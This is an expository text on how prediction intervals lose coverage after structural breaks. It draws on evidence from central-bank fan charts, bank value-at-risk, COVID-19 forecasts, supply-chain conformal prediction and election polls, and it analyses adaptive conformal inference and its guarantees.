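Economists long suspected that forecasts fail because the models behind them are badly specified. Clements and Hendry argued in a book that the dominant cause of systematic failure is a shift, during the forecast period, in the "deterministic" parts of the process, such as its long-run average. A simple model helps to explain why. Let inflation yₜ return gradually to a long-run average μ:

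yₜ₊₁ = μ + ρ(yₜ − μ) + εₜ₊₁,

where ρ is between 0 and 1 and ε is a random shock with an average of zero. The forecaster knows μ and ρ exactly and predicts μ + ρ(yₜ − μ).

Suppose ρ changes to ρ*. The error becomes (ρ* − ρ)(yₜ − μ) plus the shock. Since inflation averages μ, the extra term averages zero, so the forecasts are less accurate but not systematically too high or too low. Leaving a useful predictor out of the model has a similar effect. Hendry and Mizon prove that forecasts from less information are usually less accurate but remain unbiased, as long as the distribution doesn't change. Such an omission is fairly harmless for a conformal interval, because the calibration errors already include the resulting inaccuracy.

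If instead the long-run average moves from μ to μ*, the forecast error after the change averages (1 − ρ)(μ* − μ) every month until the forecaster notices and revises μ. With ρ = 0.8 and a rise in long-run average inflation from 2% to 7%, the forecasts are on average one percentage point too low each month. If their errors used to have a standard deviation of half a point, this is a two-standard-deviation shift and coverage is 36%. The model's design makes this worse, because its forecasts always revert towards the old average.

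Hendry and Mizon illustrate this with Japanese exports, which collapsed in the financial crisis. They fitted a model of this general kind to the annual change in the logarithm of exports, using data up to June 2008, and forecast each of the next 36 months. The forecasts were too high while exports fell and too low while they recovered. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.124, compared with a standard error of 0.039 before the crisis. If the errors had followed a bell curve centred on zero, a 90% interval based on the pre-crisis standard error would have contained only about 40% of the outcomes.

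Hendry and Mizon also tried a version that extrapolates the latest changes instead of returning to an old average. Its typical error was 0.098, and the same calculation gives coverage of about 80%. However, its standard error before the crisis was 0.0755, so its intervals would have been almost twice as wide in normal times. They compare the wider intervals to an insurance premium.

Such devices help only once the new level has appeared in the data. In March 2020, a forecast that each week's claims would equal the latest published figure would have been about 3.0 million too low for the week to 21 March and 3.4 million too low for the next. For the week to 4 April, when the U.S. Department of Labor first reported 6,606,000 claims, the error would have been only 42,000, because claims had stopped rising.

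### Expectations formed before a shift

A forecaster with the right model and all the available information will be correct on average if the distribution of outcomes doesn't change after the forecast is made. Textbooks prove this by writing the next outcome as its conditional expectation (the average outcome given what the forecaster knows) plus an error. Taking the conditional expectation of both sides shows that the average error is zero.

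Hendry and Mizon object that the proof that the forecast is unbiased takes both expectations under the same probability distribution. Suppose the outcome has a mean of μₜ today and μₜ₊₁ tomorrow, and nobody can predict the change. The expectation formed today is μₜ, so the forecast is off by μₜ₊₁ − μₜ on average. The proof shows only that the forecast would be unbiased if tomorrow's outcome came from today's distribution.

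The argument also applies to intervals, since a range that contains exactly 90% of today's distribution may contain 9% of tomorrow's. Hendry and Mizon think that shifts can sometimes be foreseen. Information about a new law or policy change may give some warning. But the forecaster needs to know what causes the shifts and must often forecast those causes too. Oil prices, for example, help to explain past inflation but are at least as hard to predict as inflation.

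Regime shifts differ from rare, extreme draws from a distribution that stays the same. By Chebyshev's inequality, an outcome ten or more standard deviations from the mean has a probability of at most 1/100 under any distribution with finite variance. Two such outcomes in a row therefore have a probability of at most 1 in 10,000 if the draws are independent. After a shift in the mean, by contrast, surprising outcomes keep occurring. The unemployment claims figures of 21 March, 28 March and 4 April 2020 were each hundreds of standard deviations above the old average, so they were not plausibly independent draws from the previous year's distribution.

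### How common instability is

In *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations* (1994; journal version 1996), Stock and Watson tested how often economic relations change. They collected 76 monthly US series for 1959 to 1993, including output, employment, prices and interest rates. For each of the 5,700 ordered pairs of series, they fitted an equation that used one series to help forecast the other, and tested whether its coefficients had stayed constant.

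One test rejected stability in more than 70% of the pairs, at a threshold that should produce false alarms in only 10%. Another, which looks for a single break at an unknown date, rejected it in about 60%. For five of the seven price series, this second test rejected stability in all 75 equations that predicted inflation from another variable. The pairs overlap heavily, so they provide far fewer than 5,700 independent pieces of evidence, but rates this high would be hard to explain by chance.

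Some of Stock and Watson's results seem to conflict with Clements and Hendry's. Their tests for shifts in the average rarely rejected stability, and they concluded that such shifts were not a major feature of the data. This may be partly because they had converted most series to changes or growth rates. A one-time jump in the level of a series becomes a single spike in its changes, so their tests could easily miss it. The results do conflict on lasting changes in growth rates, which the conversion should have preserved.

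Stock and Watson also found that methods built to follow changing coefficients seldom forecast better. In 57% of the pairs, the most accurate of 16 models assumed constant coefficients, either estimated once or re-estimated on all the data so far. Two-variable models with drifting coefficients were the most accurate in only 10% of the pairs, usually by small margins. Even when a test finds instability in 35 years of data, the instability may be too small or erratic for a forecaster to exploit.

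According to Rossi's review, a change in a model's coefficients is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in the size of its forecast errors. Several changes can offset each other, for instance when a predictor becomes more important but less variable. The errors can also grow while the coefficients stay fixed, as in the example of the omitted predictor. The 70% rejection rate therefore doesn't mean that 70% of prediction intervals would have lost coverage. To assess coverage, forecasters should examine the errors directly, preferably over short periods as well as the full record.

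### Is a break just a rare event in a larger stable process?

Hamilton (2005), in *Regime-Switching Models*, objects to the idea of a structural break. A model that gives a series one average up to some date and another afterwards may describe the past adequately, but it can't be the full probability law, because nobody could have known the date in advance. Something random must have caused the change, so a larger process must include both regimes and the chance of moving between them.

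His model makes this precise. The series follows

yₜ = c(sₜ) + φyₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where the regime sₜ is either 1 or 2 and determines the constant c. If the current regime is i, the next one is j with a fixed probability pᵢⱼ, whatever happened earlier. The forecaster observes only y and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each regime. Suppose the second regime is three standard deviations higher, φ is zero and the chance of entering it is 2% a month. If the next outcome is exactly three standard deviations above the old level, it is about 90 times as likely under the new regime as under the old one, so the probability that the regime has changed rises from 2% to 65%.

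On this view, Hendry and Mizon's forecaster used the wrong distribution, because the correct one allows for a possible shift before it happens. In the example, an interval of ±1.645 around the old level has coverage of 0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 9%, or 88.4%. Widening the interval to ±1.73 restores 90% coverage. So an unpredictable shift need not reduce marginal coverage if the forecaster knows how often shifts occur and how large they are.

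The benefits office would gain little from this. In the month of the shift, the wider interval still has only about a 10% chance of containing the outcome.

For recessions, the objection is convincing. Hamilton (2016) reports that a two-regime model fitted only to US output data gave estimates of the growth rate and persistence of expansions very similar to those obtained using the committee's dates. The model's recession probabilities, published in real time since 2005, have tracked the committee's dates well, with a delay of one quarter. A process whose regimes all keep recurring with fixed probabilities can also be stationary. The bounds for stationary series then apply, but they are useful only when the record contains many regimes.

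March 2020 is a harder case because weekly claims reached nearly ten times their previous record of 695,000. A model with two or three regimes estimated from the earlier data would have had no regime with counts that high. Some larger process may well have made such a week possible, but a forecaster could not calculate an interval from that possibility alone.

### Why a short record cannot settle the matter

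A permanent break is a special case of Hamilton's model in which the probability of staying in the second regime, p₂₂, is 1. Hamilton thinks it is usually more prudent to allow for a return to the first regime, since financial crises end and governments can reverse their policies.

Suppose a 300-month record has one average for the first 200 months and a clearly higher one for the last 100. One analyst says the change is permanent. Another says the old regime has a 1% chance of returning each month. The series had 99 chances to go back during the last 100 months and never did, which has a probability of 1 under the first view and 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%, under the second. Someone who initially considered the two views equally likely should now give the first a probability of 73%, which is far from conclusive after more than eight years of data.

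Yet the first analyst expects no return in the next ten years, while the second puts the probability of one at 70%. Their intervals for next month would be nearly the same, but they would disagree about whether that interval will still be usable in 2036.

The chance of leaving the first regime is just as uncertain. The record contains one departure in 200 months, so the best estimate is 0.5% a month. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.013% to 2.8%, which corresponds to an average regime length of between three and roughly 650 years. Recording the series daily instead of monthly would hardly help, because it would still contain only one departure.

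Statistical tests can show that the past had more than one regime, but they can't show that an old regime will return. Hamilton explains that the usual likelihood ratio test isn't valid for comparing how well models with one and two regimes fit the data. If there is really only one regime, the probabilities of moving between regimes have no true values for the estimates to approach. Other tests avoid this difficulty.

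The next regime need not resemble any earlier one. Hamilton describes a model by the statistician Siddhartha Chib in which the series never returns to an earlier regime and each break brings new parameter values. Song (2011), in *Modelling Regime Switching and Structural Breaks*, allows for both recurring and new regimes in a single model and proposes a way to tell them apart. A record with dozens of regimes could provide evidence for one pattern over the other, but when there are only two or three, the conclusion depends mostly on the forecaster's assumptions about how regimes end and what can follow them.

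## How published intervals fared in past crises

Many institutions published intervals before and during the crises of the past two decades, so their records show how far a real break can reduce coverage. Some records give the share of outcomes that fell inside the intervals. Others show only whether that share was compatible with the nominal rate, which is weaker evidence.

### Central banks

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets UK interest rates, publishes fan charts, in which progressively lighter bands surround a central forecast. Elder, Kapetanios and colleagues explain in *Assessing the MPC's fan charts* that if the same economic circumstances arose 100 times, inflation should fall within the darkest band 10 times and within the whole fan 90 times. The fan is therefore a 90% prediction interval. The committee sets the fan's width from past forecast errors and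 then adjusts it by judgement.

In the calm years before the financial crisis, the Bank's fan charts did well. The early ones were if anything too wide, and Elder and colleagues considered them a reasonably good guide to the risks. In 2008 a column in The Independent discussed two tables in which the Bank compared its February 2007 forecasts with the outcomes so far. Inflation was far outside the projected range, while growth was at the bottom of its range and seemed likely to fall below it.

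The forecast error in 2022 was larger. In August 2021 the Bank of England forecast that inflation would peak at 4.0% at the end of that year and then return gradually to 2%. According to the Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), inflation reached 10.8% in the fourth quarter of 2022, 8.2 percentage points above the forecast. Between 2015 and 2019, the typical (root mean square) error of one-year-ahead forecasts was 0.6 points.

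The report evaluates the Bank's point forecasts, not its fan charts, but its figures allow a rough estimate of how often 90% intervals based on 2015–19 errors would have covered outcomes in 2022–25 if kept unchanged. The intervals assume that one-year-ahead errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with the typical size seen in 2015–19. The last column gives their coverage if the later errors also followed a bell curve, with the average and typical size that the Bank reports.

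| One year ahead, in percentage points | Typical error 2015–19 | Typical error 2022–25 | Average outcome minus forecast 2022–25 | Approximate coverage of the static 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.6 | 3.7 | +1.9 | 20% |
| Wage growth | 0.9 | 3.1 | +2.7 | 20% |
| GDP growth | 0.5 | 1.5 | +0.1 | 40% |
| Unemployment rate | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 85% |

The later period contains at most 15 overlapping quarterly forecasts, so these percentages are only a guide. Still, the four series clearly behaved differently. Wage growth had something close to a shift in level, with nearly all of the error in one direction. The GDP growth errors mainly became more spread out. The unemployment interval would have nearly kept its coverage through the same upheaval, and the typical error in three-year-ahead unemployment forecasts fell from 1.1 points to 0.5.

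The inflation interval would probably have failed even with a different forecaster. Over 2015–25, one-year-ahead errors were about 20% larger for a simple autoregression than for the Bank, and about 10% larger for the average of outside forecasters. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2025) also found that the Bank's inflation forecasts significantly outperformed common statistical benchmarks. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), a review commissioned by the Bank, former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke compared it with six other central banks. He found that their accuracy had worsened to a similar degree and concluded that unusually large errors were "probably inevitable".

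Part of the error came from the Bank's assumptions about energy. Its forecasts take certain paths as given, including market expectations for interest rates and wholesale gas prices. The gas price path behind the August 2021 forecast was 77% below the actual price in the third quarter of 2022. When Bank staff reran the forecast with actual energy prices, the 8.2-point error shrank by about 4 points. Other global shocks explain most of the rest of the peak error, but not why the Bank's two- and three-year-ahead forecasts remained too low afterwards.

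Such assumptions make a fan chart's 90% interval harder to interpret. Bernanke gives the example of February 2021, when the Bank projected high unemployment because it had to assume that the government's furlough subsidies would end. Most people expected an extension, but the government had not yet announced one. If an outcome falls outside the interval for this reason, the forecasters may never have believed the central forecast.

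### Why the fan charts can still pass a test

Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, tested whether the fan charts' probabilities matched outcomes between 2004 and early 2025. The inflation fan charts passed all three versions of a test that combines several forecast horizons, but the GDP fan charts failed two.

The inflation fan charts could pass the tests with 2022 in the sample because coverage over a long period can stay on target despite a run of misses. An interval that missed in every quarter of 2022 and 2023 and in no other quarter would still have covered 77 of 85 quarters, or 91%. The test results also come from a single history with few crises, so they can't rule out moderate errors in the probabilities.

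Mitchell and Weale (2022), in *Censored Density Forecasts*, tested the Bank's 90% fans for GDP growth two years ahead against outcomes from early 2005 to autumn 2020. If the fans had had the right coverage, a discrepancy as large as the one they found would have had only a 3% probability. Their test can reject intervals for being too wide or too narrow, so the rejection alone doesn't show which problem the Bank had. The test also ignores the order of the misses.

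The same study reports 70% intervals whose coverage was compatible with 70% for outcomes from 1994 to 2014, which include the financial crisis. Mitchell and Weale built them from the latest 20 years of the Federal Reserve staff's errors in forecasting US GDP growth one year ahead. When they instead used all errors since 1974, coverage was not compatible with 70%, probably because the large errors of the 1970s made the later intervals too wide. However, a 70% interval may miss about 25 times in 83 quarters, so even the intervals with compatible coverage could have missed repeatedly in 2008 and 2009.

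A crisis also affects the intervals that come after it. Mitchell and Weale fitted a bell curve to the Bank of England's errors for GDP growth two years ahead. Adding the pandemic raised the curve's standard deviation from 1.98 to 3.20 percentage points, which widens a 90% interval from ±3.3 to ±5.3. When they fitted the curve to the inner 90% of errors, counting the others but ignoring their size, adding the pandemic raised the standard deviation only from 1.32 to 1.43.

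Conformal intervals are similarly insensitive to extreme errors, because the k-th smallest score doesn't depend on how large the scores above it are. This is useful after a short crisis, but after a permanent change the interval stays too narrow until enough large errors have accumulated.

### What the Bank of England has changed

Bernanke recommended abolishing the fan charts. He thought they had weak conceptual foundations, told readers little that the Bank could not convey more directly, and attracted little public attention. In their place he proposed a section on uncertainty, which could include the record of past errors, and greater use of scenarios, such as a forecast that assumes higher energy prices.

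Coroneo disagrees with replacing distributions of outcomes by scenarios. A distribution gives probabilities, whereas a scenario describes the consequences of a particular risk, and someone has to choose which scenarios to publish. Auditors also can't check afterwards whether scenarios contained the outcome as often as they should have, because scenarios have no nominal coverage.

The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all twelve of Bernanke's recommendations. It has since improved how its main model treats energy. Its published forecast is now a baseline that a majority of the committee considers reasonable, rather than the committee's best collective judgement. The committee also considers more scenarios and risk assessments alongside it. The Bank released the code for its 2026 evaluation, so outsiders can examine the errors. These changes should make it easier to learn from large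 errors, but they don't give the Bank a way to foresee the next energy shock.

### Banks' trading losses

Commercial banks issue a one-sided prediction interval every day. Its limit, called value-at-risk, is a loss that the bank's trading portfolio should exceed on usually only one day in 100, so the nominal coverage is 99%. Over 250 trading days, a correct limit should be breached two or three times. Under the traditional international rules, supervisors accept up to four breaches and generally presume that the model is faulty at ten. If breaches were independent and each day had a 1% chance of one, ten or more would occur in about one year in 4,000.

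*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk During and Before the Financial Crisis* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2014) compared the VaR limits of several large banks with their actual trading results. Before the crisis, the limits were very cautious, and losses exceeded them less often than the nominal rate implies. During the crisis, losses exceeded them too often, and the breaches came in clusters.

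O'Brien and Szerszeń also calculated limits with a standard model that raises its estimate of volatility after large gains or losses. During the crisis, losses breached these limits less often than the banks' own, and the breaches did not cluster. Much of the banks' problem therefore seems to have been that their limits adjusted slowly to volatility that was already visible. The comparison doesn't show that any model would have predicted the first large losses.

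The market turmoil of March 2020 also posed a problem for supervisors, because breaches can increase the capital a bank must hold against trading losses, and the bank may then trade less when markets most need buyers and sellers. In April 2020 the European Central Bank temporarily lowered another part of this capital requirement to compensate. Supervisors cannot tell from a count of breaches alone whether a model was poor or the market shock was one that no reasonable model would have predicted.

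### Epidemic forecasts

During the COVID-19 pandemic, dozens of research teams sent weekly forecasts to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected them in a common format and combined them into an ensemble. Teams had to submit their intervals before the outcomes were known, so nobody could adjust them to fit the results.

Cramer and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States*, assessed forecasts of deaths from April 2020 to October 2021. The ensemble was the most consistently accurate. Of the 27 individual models that had submitted regularly, about two thirds did better than a naive baseline. Forecast error, a measure that combines the width of the intervals and the size of the misses, was three to five times as large 20 weeks ahead as one week ahead.

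Cases were harder to forecast. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez et al., 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts that 24 teams made one to four weeks ahead between August 2020 and December 2021. Coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50% while cases were growing in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves.

One reason for the difference may be that deaths follow infections by several weeks, so rising cases give forecasters some warning about deaths. Forecasters have less to go on when predicting the rise in cases itself. Hospitals would have needed reliable intervals most in the weeks when coverage was worst.

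The millions of forecasts provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would, because states went through the same few national waves, often at similar times, and many teams relied on the same data. The record is strong evidence that coverage collapsed in these waves, but only a rough guide to coverage in another one. Forecasters also cannot use the differences in coverage between phases to predict when the next phase will start.

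### Supply chains

In *Conformal Prediction Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) studied conformal prediction directly, using records of business orders. Each of the eight tasks was to predict a category, such as an order's payment terms. The method produces a list of categories instead of a range, and the list should contain the correct category 90% of the time.

Lee trained the models on orders from before February 2020, calibrated them on a random half of the orders from February to July 2020, and tested them on the other half and on later orders. The random split makes the two halves exchangeable, so the guarantee applies to the other half but not to the later orders. The table gives average coverage over 50 versions of each model that differed only in their random starting values and splits.

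| What the model predicted | Number of categories | Coverage, February–July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% |
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% |
| Shipping conditions | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| Delivery terms, single item | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% |
| Delivery terms, whole order | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% |
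| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

In the abstract, Lee reports coverage losses of 0 to 86.7 points, but the largest loss implied by the averages above is 77 points. Another of Lee's tables lists a loss of 93.1 points for shipping conditions, compared with 72 in the averages above. These inconsistencies make the size of the worst failures uncertain, but three tasks clearly lost most of their coverage.

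The lists for shipping conditions also shrank from an average of seven categories to three, which indicated greater confidence even though the model was becoming less accurate. A user who took short lists as a sign of reliability would have been badly misled.

Lee attributes the largest failures to dependence on a single predictor. In the shipping conditions task, the sales document number accounted for 45% of the model's total reliance on its predictors, by a standard measure, and new orders have new numbers. Across the eight tasks, the rank correlation between this kind of concentration and the loss of coverage was 0.71 (p = 0.047). This is weak support, because the tasks share one dataset and so aren't independent, and one different result could remove the statistical significance. Lee acknowledges that the correlation doesn't establish a cause.

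A test on earlier data also complicates this explanation. Lee repeated the exercise with models trained on 2018 data, calibrated on the first half of 2019 and tested on the second half. No task lost more than 2 points of coverage, so the passage of a few months was not enough to cause the failures. Orders in late 2019 presumably had new document numbers too, so new numbers alone can't have been enough either, and something else about the orders must have changed in 2020.

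Coverage held on the sales office task because one category was so common that a model could nearly always be right by predicting it. On the shipping point task, average coverage was 72.7% but the median was 89.9%, so most versions of the model kept their coverage while others lost much of it. The loss of coverage can therefore depend on an arbitrary detail of the forecaster's model, even for the same data and the same break.

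Retraining every quarter raised average coverage for shipping conditions over February to December 2020 from 22% to only 41%. Lee also tried predicting numbers instead of categories on other datasets. Coverage fell only from 91.9% to 88.5% for the number of adverse events in clinical trials, and stayed at 99.5% for the success rates of trial sites.

### Election polls

A poll's margin of error doesn't account for unrepresentative respondents or for voters changing their minds before the election. Only the second is a change over time like those in economic data. Polls taken at the end of a campaign help separate the two, because opinions have little time to change before the vote.

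*Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls from the final three weeks of 608 state-level US election campaigns between 1998 and 2014 with the election results. The polls' typical error was about 3.5 percentage points, roughly twice what most stated margins imply. A poll of 800 people, for example, has a stated 95% margin of about ±3.5 points. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, that margin contains the result only 68% of the time.

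Polls of the same election shared, on average, about 2 points of error. Neither larger samples nor averaging the polls would remove this error. Polls of one election therefore tend to be wrong together, so fifty of them provide much less evidence about coverage than one poll from each of fifty elections.

*Election polls are 95% confident but only 60% accurate* (Kotak and Moore, 2022) reports 60% coverage for polls taken a week before an election and lower coverage for earlier polls. The lower coverage of earlier polls would be expected if some voters change their minds or decide late. But even with a week to go, when there was little time left for change, coverage was 35 percentage points below 95%.

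The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body of US pollsters, investigated the polling for the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. It found two kinds of error in the 2016 polls. Many voters in decisive states made up their minds in the last week and favoured Donald Trump, and many state polls included too many university graduates without correcting for it.

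The polls of 2020 did worse, although many pollsters had started to make that correction. Polls from the last two weeks missed the national margin by an average of 4.5 points, the largest error in 40 years, and most of the errors favoured Joe Biden. An error in the margin is usually about twice the error in one candidate's share. In its report, AAPOR ruled out late decisions as the main cause. It considered a lower willingness among Trump's supporters to take part in polls plausible, but could not prove this with the available data, since pollsters know little about the people who never answer.

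In 2024 the final national polling averages had Kamala Harris about one point ahead, and Trump won the popular vote by about 1.5 points. The error was smaller than in 2020 but in the same direction. Polls of the 2022 midterm elections, however, had almost no overall bias towards either party and were more accurate than those in any election cycle since at least 1998, according to the polling website FiveThirtyEight.

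Kotak and Moore estimate that pollsters would have to at least double their margins of error to reach 95% coverage. Widening the margins this way calibrates them on past elections, much as a conformal forecaster uses past errors. The wider margin relies on the assumption that the next election's polling error will resemble earlier ones, rather than on random sampling, and there are only a few recent presidential elections to test that assumption against.

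## Adaptive conformal inference and long-run average coverage

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) adjusts prediction intervals after every outcome, widening the next interval after a miss and narrowing it after a success. Doubling the margins of error on election polls, by contrast, would correct the intervals only once, using past elections. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced the method for data whose distribution changes in unknown ways. ACI brings long-run average coverage to the nominal rate on any data, including data with breaks, trends and crises. How much this helps a forecaster depends on how long coverage takes to reach that rate and when the misses occur.

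### The update rule

ACI uses the split conformal recipe but changes one of its inputs, the miss rate. Call the rate that goes into the recipe in period t the working miss rate, αₜ. The agency computes a 1 − αₜ interval from its past errors, waits for the outcome and then applies

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ).

Here α is the agency's fixed target for the long-run miss rate, 0.1 for 90% coverage. The term missₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. The step size γ, a positive number that the agency chooses in advance, determines how much a single outcome changes the next interval. The working rate normally starts at α₁ = α.

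Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 in their tests. A success then raises αₜ by 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0005, and a miss lowers it by 0.005 × 0.9 = 0.0045. One miss cancels nine successes, so αₜ stays level on average when one outcome in ten is a miss. After a first miss, the agency would publish a 90.45% interval instead of a 90% one, a barely noticeable change.

If αₜ falls below zero, the rule's target coverage exceeds 100% and the agency has to issue an unlimited interval. If αₜ rises above one, the interval is empty. The guarantee depends on these extreme cases.

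### Why it works on any data

The proof adds up the updates.

1. The working rate αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. It falls only after a miss, and an unlimited interval can't miss, so αₜ must be at least zero before any fall. A single fall is smaller than γ. In the same way, αₜ rises only after a success, which is impossible with an empty interval.
2. Let M be the number of misses in the first T periods. Adding the T updates together cancels all the intermediate values and leaves αₜ at the end minus α₁ = γ(αT − M).
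3. Rearranging gives M − αT = (α₁ − the final αₜ)/γ. By step 1, the right-hand side is at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/γ in size, however large T is.

Dividing by T gives the guarantee:

|M/T − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

This argument holds without any assumptions about probability, for any forecaster, however bad, and for every possible sequence of outcomes, even if an opponent sees each interval before choosing the outcome. The proof for split conformal prediction relied on exchangeability, which made each rank of the next score equally likely. This argument relies instead on the fact that an opponent can cause misses only until the interval becomes unlimited.

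### What the guarantee amounts to

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 0.905/(0.005T), or 181/T. To guarantee a share of misses within one percentage point of 10%, the agency needs 18,100 observations, which is 348 years of weekly data or 1,508 years of monthly data. With ten years of monthly data (120 observations), the bound is 151 percentage points, so it doesn't rule out any share of misses.

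Much of this looseness comes from the possibility of too few misses, which would let αₜ climb from 0.1 to 1. An office that is concerned only about too many misses can use the lower limit on αₜ alone, which gives M ≤ αT + (α + γ)/γ, or 0.1T + 21. Over 120 months, the office could therefore have up to 33 misses instead of 12, which would mean coverage of 72.5%. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (Liu, 2026) derives a one-sided limit that also comes to 33.

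These are worst cases. Gibbs and Candès also calculate the average behaviour in a simple model, where one constant working rate would give the right coverage but ACI starts from a different one. The expected number of extra misses then approaches the distance between the two rates divided by γ. If the agency needs its old 98% interval to get 90% coverage after a break, the right working rate is 0.02 rather than 0.1, and it should expect about 0.08/0.005 = 16 misses on top of the usual one in ten before αₜ settles.

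If the new errors are larger than any in the calibration data, no finite interval built from those data will contain the outcomes. Each miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, so it takes 23 misses in a row, or almost two years of monthly data, before αₜ falls below zero and the interval becomes unlimited. For an agency with only 19 past errors, the interval would become unlimited after 12 misses, because 19 errors are too few to produce a finite interval above the 95% level.

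Adding the new errors to the calibration data also shortens the run of misses. With a rolling window of the latest 120 monthly errors, the interval becomes as wide as the smallest new error after 12 misses with recalibration alone, and after eight with recalibration and ACI together.

A larger γ makes ACI react faster. The table compares γ = 0.005 with γ = 0.05, starting in each case from αₜ = 0.1.

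| | γ = 0.005 | γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible gap between the miss rate and 10% | 181/T | 19/T |
| Monthly data needed for one-point accuracy | 1,508 years | 158 years |
| Limit on misses in 120 months | 33 | 15 |
| Misses in a row before the interval is unlimited | 23 | 3 |
| Interval after one miss | 90.45% | 94.5% |
| Interval after two misses in a row | 90.9% | 99% |

The drawback is that the interval's width is unstable. If errors follow a bell curve, the 90% interval is ±1.645 standard deviations. With γ = 0.05, one miss widens it to ±1.92 and a second to ±2.58. A third makes it unlimited for at least the next seven months, since each success raises αₜ by only 0.005. Twenty successes in a row would shrink the original interval to ±1.28, which has only 80% coverage. A benefits office that used these intervals to schedule staff would be adjusting its schedule largely in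 response to chance.

The probability that the next interval contains its outcome varies around 90% even if nothing in the world changes, the outcomes are independent, and the past errors give exactly the right width for every αₜ. The standard deviation of this probability is about 1.5 percentage points for γ = 0.005 and about 5 points for γ = 0.05.

Gibbs and Candès derive a rule for the step size γ in a model where the environment moves between states and the forecaster stays fixed. The γ that minimises their bound on errors in next-interval coverage is √(2d), where d is the average change per period in the right working rate. A γ of 0.005 suits an environment in which the right rate moves by 0.08 once in 6,400 periods, and a γ of 0.05 suits one in which it does so once in 64. A monthly series with a break about every five years would therefore need a γ close to 0.05. Even in the most favourable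 case, the bound then only limits the typical (root mean square) error in next-interval coverage to 23 percentage points. The agency would also have to know in advance how often breaks occur and how large they are.

### Tests on share prices and votes

Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on the volatility of share prices. They predicted the square of a share's daily return, using a standard volatility model fitted to about five years of earlier returns. The score was the prediction error divided by the prediction. They compared ACI with a version that recalibrated on the latest 1,250 days but kept the working miss rate fixed at 0.1.

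The fixed version's coverage strayed far from 90% for long periods. For the US mortgage company Fannie Mae, the fixed version failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while ACI's coverage stayed within the range that chance alone would produce. Gibbs and Candès selected the four shares in the main comparison from a set of 12 because the fixed version clearly failed on them. This selection exaggerates ACI's typical advantage, but ACI's coverage was also good on the other eight.

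ACI's coverage swung much more widely when Gibbs and Candès used the plain error as the score instead of dividing it by the prediction. The volatility model already predicts larger errors in turbulent periods, so dividing by its prediction removes much of the change before ACI is applied. Part of the success on Fannie Mae is therefore due to the volatility model.

Their plots also average coverage over 500 trading days, half before the date shown and half after. If an interval missed on each of the first ten days of a crisis and had 90% coverage on the other 490, the average would be 88.2%. Chance alone gives such an average a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so the ten-day failure would not stand out in the plot. The results are good evidence that ACI corrects failures that would otherwise last for months or years, but they provide little evidence about the first days of a break.

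The second test used the 2020 US presidential election. On election night, The Washington Post used a conformal method to predict vote totals in counties that had not finished counting. Gibbs and Candès rebuilt the core of this method and predicted Joe Biden's votes in about 3,000 counties from demographic data and the previous election's results. They ordered the counties by time zone, from east to west, and randomly within each zone.

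The fixed version's coverage dropped sharply when the time zone changed, whereas ACI's stayed close to 90%. These plots average over 300 counties, so ten misses in a row after a change of time zone would lower the average by only about three percentage points. The order was also easier for ACI than a real election night, because the test left out the tendency of large urban counties to report late, and ACI received each county's result before predicting the next. Gibbs and Candès list delayed outcomes and outcomes that arrive in batches as open problems.

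### Choosing the step from the data

Several later methods were designed to avoid choosing γ in advance. In 2022, Zaffran and colleagues proposed aggregated ACI, which runs ACI with several step sizes in parallel and averages their working rates, giving more weight to the step sizes that have performed best. Gibbs and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, object that these weights depend on each step size's whole history. After a long calm period, small step sizes have such a good record that the method may be slow to shift weight away from them. Gibbs and Candès's version, dynamically tuned ACI, gives more weight to recent performance. They ran it with eight step sizes between 0.001 and 0.128.

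In one simulation, the average of the data jumped back and forth by small amounts, then large amounts, then small amounts again. Tuned ACI increased its step when the large jumps began and reduced it when they ended, while aggregated ACI was slow to increase its step and never reduced it. On real share prices the two methods performed almost identically, except that aggregated ACI reacted slowly to a sharp rise in Fannie Mae's volatility around 2009.

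Gibbs and Candès also forecast COVID-19 cases one week ahead in US counties and report coverage, averaged over 200 days, for four large urban counties with complete data. Both methods corrected for the successive waves. With a fixed working rate, coverage swung widely in some counties and was persistently off target in others.

Tuned ACI keeps the exact long-run guarantee only if its own settings shrink over time, which would make it less responsive. Gibbs and Candès recommend keeping the settings constant and found the resulting bias too small to matter in their examples.

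*Strongly adaptive* methods aim to perform well over time periods of any length. They limit regret, which is the total loss from the widths a method chose minus the total loss from the best single width in hindsight. The loss depends on how far each width was from the error that occurred. Gui and colleagues note that a limit on regret doesn't by itself imply coverage. Suppose every forecast is off by exactly 10,000 claims. If the half-width approaches 10,000 from below but never reaches it, average regret shrinks to zero even though every interval misses.

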